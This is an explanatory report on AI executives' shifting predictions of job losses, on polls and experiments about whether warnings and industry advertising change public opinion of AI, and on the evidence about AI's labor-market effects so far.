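| Date | Speaker | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | "Jobs are definitely going to go away, full stop" |
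| 2024 | Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | AI models are "fundamentally labor-replacing tools" |
| January 2025 | Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | AI will probably write code like a mid-level engineer this year |
| May 2025 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years |
| January 2026 | Amodei | AI is a "general labor substitute for humans" |
| Early 2026 | Suleyman | AI will fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months |
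| May 2026 | Amodei | If AI does 90% of a job, people will do the other 10% and be ten times as productive |
| May 2026 | Altman | "I'm delighted to be wrong about this" |
| June 2026 | Suleyman | The forecast was about tasks, and "that does not mean jobs" |
| June 2026 | Amodei | Lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" |

Altman's views were more mixed than the table suggests. He has long predicted that AI will destroy many jobs, but in recent years he has also predicted that new ones will replace them. The economics writer Noah Smith, in an essay that Asia Times republished, notes that Altman warned of "a new idle class" in 2014 and wrote in 2021 that the price of many kinds of labor would fall toward zero. In 2024, Altman wrote that people would not run out of things to do.

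### The change of tone in 2026

Altman made the clearest reversal, at a conference in Sydney on May 26, 2026. He had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level office jobs by then, but said "my intuitions were just off," according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Retracts AI Job Cut Prediction*.

Amodei's change was smaller. At an event on May 5, he invoked the Jevons paradox (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*). In the 19th century, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal, because people found more uses for cheaper steam power. Similarly, if AI makes lawyers more productive, legal work gets cheaper and people buy more of it.

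The number of lawyers could still fall. If each lawyer can do ten times as much work, clients have to buy ten times as much to keep the same number employed. Amodei also said at the event that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause "big disruption", since workers and employers need time to adjust. A month later he again warned of lasting job losses and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone.

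Others at Anthropic had not softened their warnings. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) reports that in the same week as Altman's reversal, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah told a Vatican conference that AI might well displace workers on a very large scale.

Business leaders outside the AI companies had become less pessimistic too. 凤凰网科技's *美国科技巨头态度突变* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report, cites a survey by the consulting firm EY-Parthenon. In it, the share of chief executives who expected AI investment to lead to large job cuts fell from about 46% in January 2025 to 20% in May 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs head David Solomon had called the panic about AI taking jobs overblown since at least late 2025.

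Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has long predicted that AI will create more jobs than it destroys. The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI 'doom marketing' critics* (2026) reports that Huang called the idea of AI wiping out half of all jobs "ridiculous". Huang also argues that such predictions do harm. About ten years ago, people predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete, but there is now a shortage of them. Huang thinks the forecasters confused the task of reading scans with the job of caring for patients. Smith notes that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has also attacked predictions of mass job losses.

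The radiology example shows that a job can survive even when its best-known task can be automated, but it doesn't show that other jobs will, especially those made up mostly of tasks AI does well. Huang and Andreessen also have a financial interest in the argument, since Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, Andreessen invests in startups, and a public backlash could hurt both businesses.

### Sales pitch or sincere warning

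Some critics think the warnings were advertising. A company can hope to earn far more from software that replaces junior lawyers than from software that helps them, because it can charge a law firm part of their salaries instead of part of its software budget. Investors can therefore read a prediction that AI will replace half of junior office workers as an estimate of how much AI companies could earn. Amodei gave the 2025 interview after a day onstage promoting Anthropic's new models, and in February 2026 the company raised $30 billion. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* adds that describing AI as dangerous supports the idea that only a few companies can build it safely. In a call that Axios quotes, Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, described the warnings as "part fundraising" and probably part ego.

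Two facts fit this explanation poorly. In the 2025 interview, Amodei also suggested that the government take perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue and redistribute it, which would cost Anthropic money. The leaders also softened their message while OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, when a pitch to investors should have been most useful. But a company about to sell shares has reason not to alarm politicians and customers, so the softer message may also have had a commercial motive.

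One reason to think Amodei's warnings are sincere is that he has kept repeating them even though they are unpopular. He told Axios in 2025 that AI companies "have a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming." By June 2026, people across the industry had criticized the warnings, and dropping them would have been easier. Smith thinks the warnings were bad politics but calls them reasonable for someone who believes that AI progress is inevitable, because they give governments time to strengthen the welfare system.

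Lichtenberg suggests that Amodei softened his tone in May because of new evidence or because his old message was politically damaging. The economist David Autor told the Wall Street Journal that both could be true of technology leaders in general. They may have noticed that the labor market was not collapsing, and also that it is bad business to say your product will destroy the economy. Their public statements alone don't show why their tone changed. Their motives also don't determine whether the warnings changed public opinion, because a sincere warning can frighten people as much as one meant to sell a product.

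### The argument that the warnings backfired

Smith argues that the public heard such warnings as a threat. Amodei may see AI progress as inevitable, but most people probably see it as something society can choose to allow or stop. To them, someone who predicts mass unemployment while building the technology that would cause it sounds like they are announcing a plan. In March 2026 Smith summed up the industry's message as a promise to put people and their descendants "on welfare forever" and perhaps wipe out humanity.

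People in government and the industry have made similar complaints. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said company leaders were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public." Several chief executives told Axios privately that they feared a movement to ban AI before the 2028 election.

Axios and Gizmodo both support this argument with an NBC News (2026) poll of 1,000 registered voters, interviewed between February 27 and March 3, 2026. NBC News asked them to rate politicians, institutions and other subjects, including AI. Of those voters, 26% rated AI positively (5% very, 21% somewhat), 46% rated it negatively (22% very, 24% somewhat) and 27% were neutral, with a margin of error of about 3 points.

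Axios points out that AI was less popular than ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency, which 38% of voters rated positively. But ICE also had a higher share of negative ratings, 56%, because few voters were neutral about it. Subtracting negative from positive ratings gives −20 for AI and −18 for ICE, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The 26% figure also depends on the neutral option. A Fox News poll found that 43% of voters had a favorable opinion of AI and 54% had an unfavorable one. Those add up to 97%, so Fox apparently offered no neutral answer. Similarly, when NBC asked voters to weigh AI's benefits against its risks, 34% thought the benefits were greater and 57% thought the risks were, according to The Washington Times (2026).

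NBC's poll confirms that more voters view AI negatively than positively, which other polls had already found. NBC's release contains no earlier rating of AI, so the poll cannot show that AI had become less popular, and it does not show why people disliked it. To test whether the warnings caused these negative views, we need surveys from before and after the warnings.

### Testing the argument against the timing

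In Pew's surveys, general concern about AI rose most between December 2022 and August 2023, about two years before Amodei's interview. Altman was already predicting job losses in 2023, but much else about AI was in the news that year.

Pew's question about jobs is a more direct test. The share of Americans expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026, a larger rise than chance is likely to explain (Pew Research Center, 2026).

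The public's fear therefore mostly predates Amodei's warning. Even if the 2025 and 2026 statements caused the whole increase, they would account for only 7 of the 71 points. The net shift came from people who had expected little difference (down 4 points) or were "not sure" (down 2 points), while the share expecting more jobs stayed at 5%.

Park gives the percentages expecting fewer jobs by age:

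| Age | August 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61 | 73 |
| 30–49 | 66 | 74 |
| 50–64 | 69 | 72 |
| 65 and over | 58 | 63 |

The rise was largest among people under 30, who have the most to lose if entry-level jobs disappear. This could reflect warnings about those jobs, but it could just as easily reflect young people finding it harder to get hired, or hearing from friends who did.

The timing of the rise in young adults' general concern about AI only partly supports either explanation. The share of under-30s who were more concerned than excited rose from 39% in August 2024 to 47% in June 2025 and 55% in June 2026. The 2025 survey began twelve days after Amodei's interview appeared, so most of the first rise probably happened before many people could have heard his warning. During the second rise, leaders repeated such warnings, but AI also improved a great deal and companies announced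 more layoffs.

After the more hopeful statements of May 2026, Pew's June survey found no sign that pessimism had fallen, and by October Americans' views of AI had become more negative on several measures. This is only weak evidence that the warnings were not the main cause of pessimism, because a few hopeful speeches may not undo a year of warnings, and Amodei soon went back to warning.

There is also good evidence that many people would have worried without these warnings. Job loss was already one of the main reasons Americans gave for being concerned about AI in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. People also fear technologies that AI leaders rarely discuss. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Among respondents who had not read a political message, 66%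 expected AI to reduce employment, and 61% expected the same of industrial robots. The results were similar in all three countries.

Battiston and colleagues also found that only 24% knew that language models work by prediction, less than the 33% or so that random guessing among the three possible answers would have produced. Many people evidently preferred one of the two wrong answers, that the models follow predefined rules or that they copy the way the human brain works. But someone can misunderstand how a chatbot works and still be right that it will take jobs, and the two results alone cannot show that one belief leads to the other.

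### Experiments with forecasts and political messages

UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, who surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Three randomly chosen groups read that experts expected AI and robots to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. One group read that this would happen by 2026, another by 2030 and the third by 2060. A fourth group read no forecast.

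Worry about losing jobs to technology was modestly higher in Menon and Zhang's three forecast groups combined than in the group without a forecast. Only the 2060 forecast raised worry significantly on its own, perhaps because people found it more believable than a prediction of disruption within two years. The forecasts hardly changed support for policies such as retraining or a universal basic income.

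The university's headline is misleading, because the experiment found that a forecast added little to people's worry, not that they had little worry to begin with. The effect may have been small because people's views on automation are hard to change, or because most people had already heard so many similar predictions by 2024 that one more made little difference. In the second case, repeated warnings could still have had a large effect over the years.

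Battiston and colleagues randomly assigned people to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation, written as if by a politician, or to read nothing. The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. The optimistic one predicted new jobs and higher productivity and promised to promote the technology. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, from people who read nothing.

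| Response | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentions job losses as an argument | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |

Without reading a statement, 64% already wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement shifted both answers more than the optimistic one. Part of the effect on arguments may be repetition, since people who have just read about job losses are likely to mention them when a survey asks for arguments a minute later.

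Warnings about jobs can change which policies people favor, but the statements did not make people more politically active. Battiston and colleagues offered respondents a choice of real petitions on Change.org. Reading an optimistic or balanced statement reduced willingness to sign one by about 3 points, and only around 3% of all respondents went on to sign.

### The experiment with managers

*Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2025) found much larger effects among people who decide how their teams use AI. In November 2025, the researchers recruited about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain from an online panel and randomly assigned each to watch one of three two-minute videos. One summarized evidence that AI can replace workers, another summarized evidence that it makes them more productive, and the third gave neutral facts about AI companies.

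Managers who saw the video about job losses became less willing to adopt AI or recommend it to their organization, by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary). This means about two-thirds of them were less favorable to AI than the average manager who had watched the neutral video. They also planned to hire fewer people or cut more staff, a smaller effect of 0.2 standard deviations.

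The productivity video had no significant effect on average, and the researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.2 standard deviations. This is probably because most managers already believed its message. Before watching, more than 70% viewed AI positively, and only 13% expected it mainly to replace workers. The productivity video did make managers whose teams rarely used AI more willing to recommend AI, by about 0.2 standard deviations.

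This is the best evidence that news about job losses can turn people against AI, and it fits Smith's argument better than Menon and Zhang's result does. The results may differ because a narrated video citing research is probably more persuasive than a short text with a forecast. The researchers also measured different things, and a manager can decide not to promote AI without worrying more about losing their own job.

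The result may not apply to the general public, which was much more pessimistic than these managers from the start and so had less room to become more negative. Merritt and colleagues also measured intentions immediately after the video, not what managers did in the following months. None of these experiments tested a warning from the head of an AI company, whom people might trust more because of their expertise or less because of their financial interest.

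### Workers who use AI more worry more

Many workers learn about AI by using it in their own jobs, as well as from company leaders. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 25,100 American workers in six rounds between December 2024 and March 2026. It asked how likely they thought they were to lose their job within two years to generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. The average answer was 20% overall, 25% among people who used AI at work and 18% among those who did not.

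These averages make the fear look more widespread than it is. Among workers who did not use AI, 53% put the chance below 5%, but a minority who gave much higher numbers pulled the average up. Some of that minority may have answered "50%" to mean they had no idea, as people often do when a survey asks for a probability.

Among workers who used AI, those who used it more were more afraid of job loss. Workers who used it ten more hours a week put the chance of job loss 3.2 percentage points higher, even when compared with people of similar age, education and occupation. Users with above-average fear were less likely than those with below-average fear to use AI for writing (34% versus 49%) and more likely to use it for programming (17% versus 13%).

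Hartley and colleagues conclude that people learn what AI can do by using it. Someone who uses it to polish a report sees a helpful tool, while a programmer who watches it write a whole program sees it do the central part of their job. If they are right, improvements in AI could raise fear of job loss even without warnings from company leaders. But the survey did not assign people to use AI, so workers who already fear for their jobs may be using it more to keep up, and employers may be pushing it hardest in occupations where they plan to cut staff.

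The sample is also less reliable than its size suggests, because it came from Dynata, the supplier of opt-in respondents that AP-NORC used for part of its environmental surveys. This matters more for the 20% average than for the comparison between light and heavy users.

### Job losses so far

Hartley and colleagues compared these fears with what had happened in the labor market. They ranked occupations by how much of their work language models could speed up, then checked whether the most exposed had done worse than others since ChatGPT's release. For every additional 10 points of expected AI use in an occupation, job advertisements fell by 2.7% relative to other occupations, and the monthly share of workers who became unemployed rose by 0.14 points, from about 1.1%. Both changes could be due to chance.

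The researchers say their results rule out anything close to mass displacement. The data are still consistent with a smaller but serious effect, an increase of up to 0.37 percentage points in the share of workers becoming unemployed each month, which would be a third more than usual. The data on job advertisements end in February 2025 and those on unemployment in late 2025, before much of the recent improvement in AI.

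Hartley and colleagues got a different result in one check, when they ranked occupations by a measure from Anthropic that relies mostly on how people use AI. With that measure, job advertisements fell by a statistically significant 11%. They give this result less weight because companies that are already cutting costs may adopt AI faster, so the cuts could have caused the AI use. That objection is reasonable, but it does not show that AI had no effect.

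Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, found no large effect either. According to Lichtenberg, McCrory reported in July 2026 that unemployment had not risen faster in occupations where people use Claude to automate many tasks. He explained that AI is good at some tasks and bad at others, and that there is no occupation in the government's database for which Claude handles every task. Anthropic had reason to reassure people because it was about to sell shares, but McCrory was also contradicting its chief executive's best-known prediction.

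The main exception is young people. McCrory found that employers had become slower to hire them in the occupations most exposed to AI, which matches earlier research at Stanford. Hiring can slow without layoffs, and people who are still studying or have stopped looking for work do not count as unemployed. A graduate can therefore be right that AI has made it harder to find a first job even though the national unemployment rate is low.

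National figures through late 2026 are still far from what Amodei described. Unemployment was 4.2% in June and 4.0% in November, although HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) reports that hiring had stalled. 华尔街见闻's *奥特曼认错、阿莫迪改口* (2026), a Chinese article on the leaders' change of tone, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that, over the previous year, AI had eliminated about 16,000 more American jobs a month than it created. At that rate, it would take more than 50 years to put another 10 million people out of work, which is roughly the number needed to raise unemployment from 4% to 10%.

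Layoff announcements are less reliable evidence, because a company can blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or deny a connection to avoid criticism. Amazon, for instance, said its 16,000 job cuts had nothing to do with AI, although its chief executive had earlier predicted that AI would shrink the workforce. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The same article estimates that construction work tied to data centers is 319,000 jobs above its earlier trend. However, few laid-off office workers are likely to become electricians, and many of the construction jobs will end when the buildings are finished.

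Companies that use AI heavily have not generally shrunk. A study by the financial technology company Ramp and the data company Revelio Labs, cited in the Wall Street Journal report, found that employment grew about 10% faster at the companies that spent the most on AI than at similar companies that had not adopted it. Growing companies may have more money to spend on AI, and the heavy spenders could be taking business from competitors that then cut jobs.

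The public's main expectation may still prove correct. Pew asked about the next 20 years, and two or three years of modest job losses are too little evidence to predict what much stronger AI will do by 2046. It is also too early to judge Amodei's five-year forecast, which runs until May 2030. Believing that AI has already put millions of Americans out of work would be a misconception, but these surveys did not ask about that.

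Workers' average estimate of a 20% chance of losing their job to AI within two years would be right only if job losses sped up enormously. At Goldman's rate of 16,000 jobs a month, the net loss over two years would be about 400,000, or roughly one in 400 American jobs. More people than that will lose a job to AI, because the net figure subtracts jobs gained, but even ten times as many would be about 2.5%. The period that workers were asked about in the latest survey does not end until March 2028.

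## Industry advertising and experiments on whether messages change opinion

Since mid-2025, companies and political groups that want the public to accept AI have raised or announced more than $200 million for advertising and election campaigns. None appears to have published evidence that the advertising changed people's opinions. In experiments, reading a short text about AI can change the answers people give a few minutes later, and bad news tends to change them more than good news.

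### Who has paid for advertising

The table lists the main campaigns with a published figure. Only the first and third rows show money that the sponsor has actually spent.

| Sponsor | Period | Money | Message | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Nov.–Dec. 2025 | $6.4 million spent | Data centers bring jobs | TV viewers in eight state capitals |
| Leading the Future and Build American AI | From Nov. 2025 | $10 million announced | One national AI policy should override state laws | Congress |
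| Build American AI | By March 2026 | $500,000–$600,000 spent | Help American AI "beat China" | Potential supporters online |
| Build American AI | From Aug. 2026 | About $50 million on hand | Build data centers while protecting communities | Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin |
| Innovation Council | 2026 midterms | $100 million announced | Support for President Trump's AI agenda | Voters |

The figures for Meta come from Magzter's *META AD CAMPAIGN AIMS TO SWAY PUBLIC OPINION OF DATA CENTRES*. The New York Times' *Meta Campaigns to Change Opinions on Data Centers* (2026) describes one of the ads, about a data center in Altoona, Iowa, a town of 20,000. The camera moves from a diner to a farm to a high school football field while a narrator praises the data center's effect on the local economy. The ads may have been meant for legislators as much as for the public, since state capitals are a good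 place to reach legislators. Diane Papan, a California legislator, told the newspaper she worried that towns would commit to the industry and regret it in ten years.

Build American AI is the advocacy arm of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums). According to Axios' *AI advocacy group touts 500,000 supporters* (2026), the super PAC has raised more than $125 million, with contributions from OpenAI's Greg Brockman, the investor Joe Lonsdale and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Build American AI is a nonprofit and does not have to name its donors, as Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) noted when the group started. Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025), a reprint of a CNBC story, describes the campaign aimed at Congress.

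The group's newest campaign is about data centers. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reports that the group plans to spend millions of dollars, starting in three states and expanding as legislatures prepare bills for 2027. The campaign praises Texas governor Greg Abbott's policy of making companies pay for the infrastructure they need, and so accepts one of the opponents' main demands, that households should not pay for data centers.

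The Innovation Council belongs to Taylor Budowich, a former White House official. MediaPost's *Group Initiates $100M Ad Campaign Promoting Trump's AI Agenda* reports that the group supports faster data center construction and opposes state AI safety laws.

Some of this money pays for ads that don't improve AI's image. A CNN story carried by the television station KION describes a Leading the Future ad for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for Congress in Texas. The ad calls Gober a "Trump conservative" and never mentions AI directly, only "promoting American technology investment". It could help elect a politician who is friendly to the industry without making any voter like AI more.

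AI companies have also advertised themselves. In July 2026 Meta released a 60-second film with the slogan "the future is for everyone", and Anthropic released one about finding "hope in hard questions" (Wilkins, 2026, *The AI Industry Has Acted So Badly That It's Now Dealing With*). Meta's film includes the line "We're betting on people, and we like those odds" (Hall, 2026, *Meta bets on people in a wildly optimistic AI promo*). A commentator told Fortune (2026) that the film recalls Facebook's early years, when the company promised to bring friends and families together. OpenAI used a retro style for its ads in June, which MediaPost's *OpenAI Embraces Retro Ads To Humanize AI Ahead Of IPO* (2026) links to a possible IPO.

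These companies are also competitors, and their ads can make the industry look worse. Anthropic's Super Bowl commercial in February 2026 attacked the idea of putting ads in chatbot conversations, which OpenAI was planning to do. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, called the commercial "dishonest" and "deceptive".

### What critics of AI spend

A total for the other side is harder to find. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. That is less than a sixth of what Leading the Future has raised. Anthropic also develops AI itself, so it is not a critic of AI in the usual sense.

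Critics also reach more people than their advertising budgets suggest. Opponents of Project Blue in Tucson made their case at public meetings and in the local news, which costs very little. Company leaders' own warnings about jobs also gave critics free publicity.

### Whether the advertising worked

Build American AI reported at least 500,000 supporters by early March 2026. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that the group had gathered most of them through online ads, which were viewed 10 to 12 million times and cost $500,000 to $600,000, or about a dollar per name. The ads found people willing to give their contact details, but many of them may already have agreed with the message.

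National polls cannot show whether the ads worked either. Opposition to data centers rose sharply in the months after Meta's television campaign, but without the ads it might have risen even more in the places where they ran. Wilkins argues that the public is rejecting the companies' July commercials, but the Pew and Gallup polls the article cites are from February and March, before those commercials appeared.

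A sponsor could measure an ad's effect by showing it in randomly chosen television markets, then polling people in those markets and in others. Companies may well do this privately. Without their results, the best public evidence comes from experiments in which researchers, not advertisers, wrote or chose the messages.

### Two texts about AI and the environment

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans from Prolific, an opt-in panel, to five groups. Two groups read a positive text about AI and the environment, two read a negative one, and the fifth read nothing. Each text came in two versions, one citing a scientific study and the other a news article.

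The positive text said that AI alone could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050. AI combined with efficiency policies and low-carbon power could cut the buildings' energy use by 40% and their carbon emissions by up to 90%.

The negative text said that putting AI into every Google search would take 29.2 billion kilowatt-hours a year, as much electricity as Ireland uses. It also said that AI's worldwide electricity use could grow by another 85 to 134 billion kilowatt-hours, comparable to what the Netherlands, Argentina or Sweden uses.

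The table shows how far each text moved the average answer, compared with reading nothing. All scales run from −100 to 100. An asterisk marks a difference that could easily be due to chance.

| Response | Positive text | Negative text |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| AI will be good for humanity | +1.8* | −10.5 |
| AI companies should face stricter environmental rules | −4.2* | +5.4 |
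| Government should subsidize AI-enabled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |
| Prefers an AI thermostat to an ordinary one | +11.2 | +2.3* |
| Expects to use chatbots more | −0.6* | −9.3 |
| Likely to buy a chatbot subscription | +8.0 | −4.1* |

Participants who read nothing averaged 8.5 on the environment question, slightly on the positive side. In AP-NORC's September 2025 survey, almost twice as many Americans expected AI to hurt the environment as expected it to help. The Prolific participants were therefore probably friendlier to AI than the public is.

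According to the paper's abstract, the positive text reduced support for regulation, but the result for all versions combined does not meet the researchers' own standard for ruling out chance. Only the version citing a news article had a clear effect, of 6 points. The negative text's effect on subsidies is also uncertain, because without the statistical controls it could be due to chance.

The last three rows show what people said they would prefer or do, not whether they bought a thermostat or stopped using a chatbot. Brodeur and colleagues also asked about three other appliances. The positive text made people more interested in AI refrigerators and washing machines but had no clear effect on interest in AI security cameras. The negative text had no clear effect on interest in any of the three.

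Part of this pattern comes from the subjects of the two texts. The positive text was about technology in buildings, and it changed opinions of heating systems and thermostats. The negative text mentioned ChatGPT, and it reduced how much people expected to use chatbots. But the positive text also made people more willing to pay for a chatbot, which suggests that some of them think of all AI as one thing.

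### What the negative text says about misconceptions

The negative text that Brodeur and colleagues used came from a 2023 article by de Vries, which also converted the "ten times a Google search" remark into an energy figure. The text's figure of 29.2 billion kilowatt-hours a year works out to about 8.9 watt-hours per search at 9 billion searches a day. This is 37 times the 0.24 watt-hours that Google later reported for its median chatbot prompt. Several hundred people therefore read a figure that now looks far too high, although Brodeur and colleagues did not set out to test a misconception.

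Those people became more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, by 10.5 points on a 200-point scale. They also became about 6 points more pessimistic about its effects on their own lives and on their work, although these two results are less reliable. So an alarming claim about energy can make people like AI somewhat less in general, at least for a few minutes. The exaggerated figure may not have been the cause, because the text also included the other projections and called AI's electricity use a serious problem for the climate. A version with accurate numbers might have had the same effect.

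All four versions also lowered how well informed people said they were about AI and the environment, by about 4 to 5 points. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that people had not previously tried to reconcile AI's energy use with the energy it might save. The drop may also mean that people hold these opinions loosely, which would make them easier to change in an experiment.

### Articles about AI's benefits and risks

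An experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025 tested general messages about AI's benefits and dangers. In May 2024 the researchers surveyed about 3,000 Americans from an opt-in panel. One group read an invented 426-word news article, "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All", which described better medical diagnoses, more efficient work, safer streets and personalized teaching. Another group read an article of about the same length about AI's dangers in the same areas, such as students who never learn to write. A third group read only a one-sentence definition of AI, which the other two groups also saw.

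The table shows the changes on scales from 1 to 7, compared with the third group.

| Response | Article on benefits | Article on risks |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have positive effects on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| AI's benefits outweigh its risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Supports further development of AI | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Federal regulation of AI is important | No clear effect | +0.21 |

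The article on risks had two to three times the effect of the article on benefits. It also made people less confident that science can solve problems without creating new ones and more likely to say scientists should understand all the possible problems before releasing more AI. The article on benefits did not change either answer.

The comparison with the third group is flawed because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and people in the third group had no article to skip. The remaining readers were therefore probably more patient than the third group, which could explain some of the difference between the readers and that group. This matters less when comparing the two articles with each other.

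Length and detail may also matter. An earlier American experiment used single sentences, one saying that AI could solve many of the world's problems and another that it could end humanity. Support for developing AI was 59% after the first sentence, 55% after the second and 58% without either. A commercial's slogan is closer to those single sentences than to a 400-word article.

Experiments by Battiston and colleagues and by Merritt and colleagues also found that pessimistic statements about jobs moved opinion more than optimistic ones. The negative texts may have been better written or more specific, since researchers can't ensure that two opposite messages are equally strong. But if bad news about AI generally has the larger effect, advertisers would need to reach more people than critics do to keep opinion where it is.

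### Energy labels on chatbots

Information can also change what people do with AI. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) asked 365 people in Britain to choose between two chatbots with the same name, one rated five stars for performance and the other three. A randomly chosen group also saw energy labels like those on European refrigerators, which gave the five-star chatbot an F and the three-star one a B.

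The labels raised the share of people who chose the three-star chatbot from 4.7% to 39.3%. The effect was larger among people who cared more about the environment.

After choosing, people used the chatbot, which was the same system (OpenAI's GPT-4o mini) whichever version they had picked. Among those who had seen the labels, people who chose the "efficient" version still rated it lower. Their median satisfaction score was 5.33, compared with 6.00 for the other version, and their median quality score was 5.00, compared with 5.33. Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, because people expected a worse chatbot and judged it accordingly.

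That explanation is plausible but unproven. The researchers randomly decided who saw the labels, but people chose their own chatbot. Those who picked the efficient one may be harder to please, or less fond of AI to begin with. Randomly assigning people to a version would have been a stronger test.

The researchers did not ask whether energy information changed people's attitudes to AI. Many people acted on the information, but in a short task with nothing at stake. The letter grades also gave no amounts. An F indicates that one chatbot uses more energy than another, but not that an ordinary reply from either takes only a fraction of a watt-hour. Accurate labels of this kind could therefore lead people to overestimate how much their own use harms the environment.

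The paper's own introduction overstates GPT-3's water use, putting a single medium-length reply at half a liter, which is 10 to 50 times the original estimate.

### How message tests differ from experiments

Advertisers and campaign groups use message tests more often than experiments. Unlike an experiment, a message test has no comparison group. It relies on people to say whether the message changed their minds, which they are not good at judging.

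The Rainey Center, a think tank in Washington, used this method in two online polls of about 1,000 registered voters each. It told respondents that modern data centers recycle water as car washes do, that many fill their cooling systems once and reuse the water for up to ten years, and that some newer ones need very little. It then asked, "Does knowing this information change your view of data centers?"

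| Answer (%) | February 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More supportive | 33 | 37 |
| Less supportive | 13 | 6 |
| Difference | +20 | +31 |

The Rainey Center's first report on the polls, *Data Centers* (2026), says that the case against data centers "collapses when voters hear the truth." Its second, also titled *Data Centers* (2026), says that support "swings by a net +31 points," but the poll did not find that support rose by 31 points. Most people reported no change. Those who said they were more supportive could include people who already liked data centers, as 29% of voters did in May, and opponents who were now slightly less opposed. The center never asked voters again whether their view of data centers was favorable, so the polls don't show whether anyone changed sides.

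The question's wording also encouraged a favorable answer. It presented the statement as something voters now knew, gave no opposing facts, and immediately asked about the statement's effect. In May the center tested eight other arguments for data centers, and all eight produced a positive balance, from 24 points for a warning that family photos might end up in Chinese data centers to 37 for the strongest. Since every argument succeeded, part of any one argument's score probably comes from people's tendency to agree with whatever they have just heard.

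In the May poll, the center asked voters whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI, both before and after they heard three arguments against the fear of job losses. One argument was that unemployment had stayed around 4%. The share who were more concerned was 57% before the arguments and 59% after. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that the arguments reassured voters.

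Opinion outside the test was also moving the other way. In the center's own polls, the lead for putting local worries about electricity and water ahead of building data centers in the United States grew from 10 points in February to 20 in May, while the water message's score rose.

In its first report, the Rainey Center calls on the industry and the Trump administration to educate the public, and it praises Trump's plan for companies to build their own power plants. It does not say in either report who paid for the polls.

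The statement about water was selective rather than false. Some data centers do reuse the same water for years, but others evaporate a lot of it. WIRED reports that Google's highest-consuming site, in Iowa, used about 2.7 million gallons a day in 2024. The statement also left out that cooling without evaporation tends to take more electricity. An industry group, the AI Infrastructure Coalition, made a similar claim in a November 2025 article for Fox News, calling water use "minimal and often recycled". Energy systems researcher Fengqi You told WIRED that water use depends on the climate, the technology and the source of electricity, so voters can't learn much about the data center planned near them from a single sentence about "modern data centers".

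The highest-scoring argument in May was less accurate. The argument was that "a lot of lies" had spread about data centers and that new ones "bring their own power instead of drawing from the grid". Some do, but many draw from the grid, which is why the grid operator PJM has had to plan for so much new demand.

Critics of AI run message tests too. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, wanted to find out which warnings would get Americans to sign petitions or contact their representatives. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to be more concerned about AI's risks. The team showed 1,063 people four messages at a time, drawn from a set of 18, and asked which was the most and which the least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about human extinction did worst.

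This method avoids one weakness of the Rainey Center's polls, which let people approve of every message. But it only ranks messages against one another, so even the top-ranked message might not change anyone's mind. The researchers' focus groups are one reason to doubt that it would, because participants cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected that concern with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

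### What the results imply outside a survey

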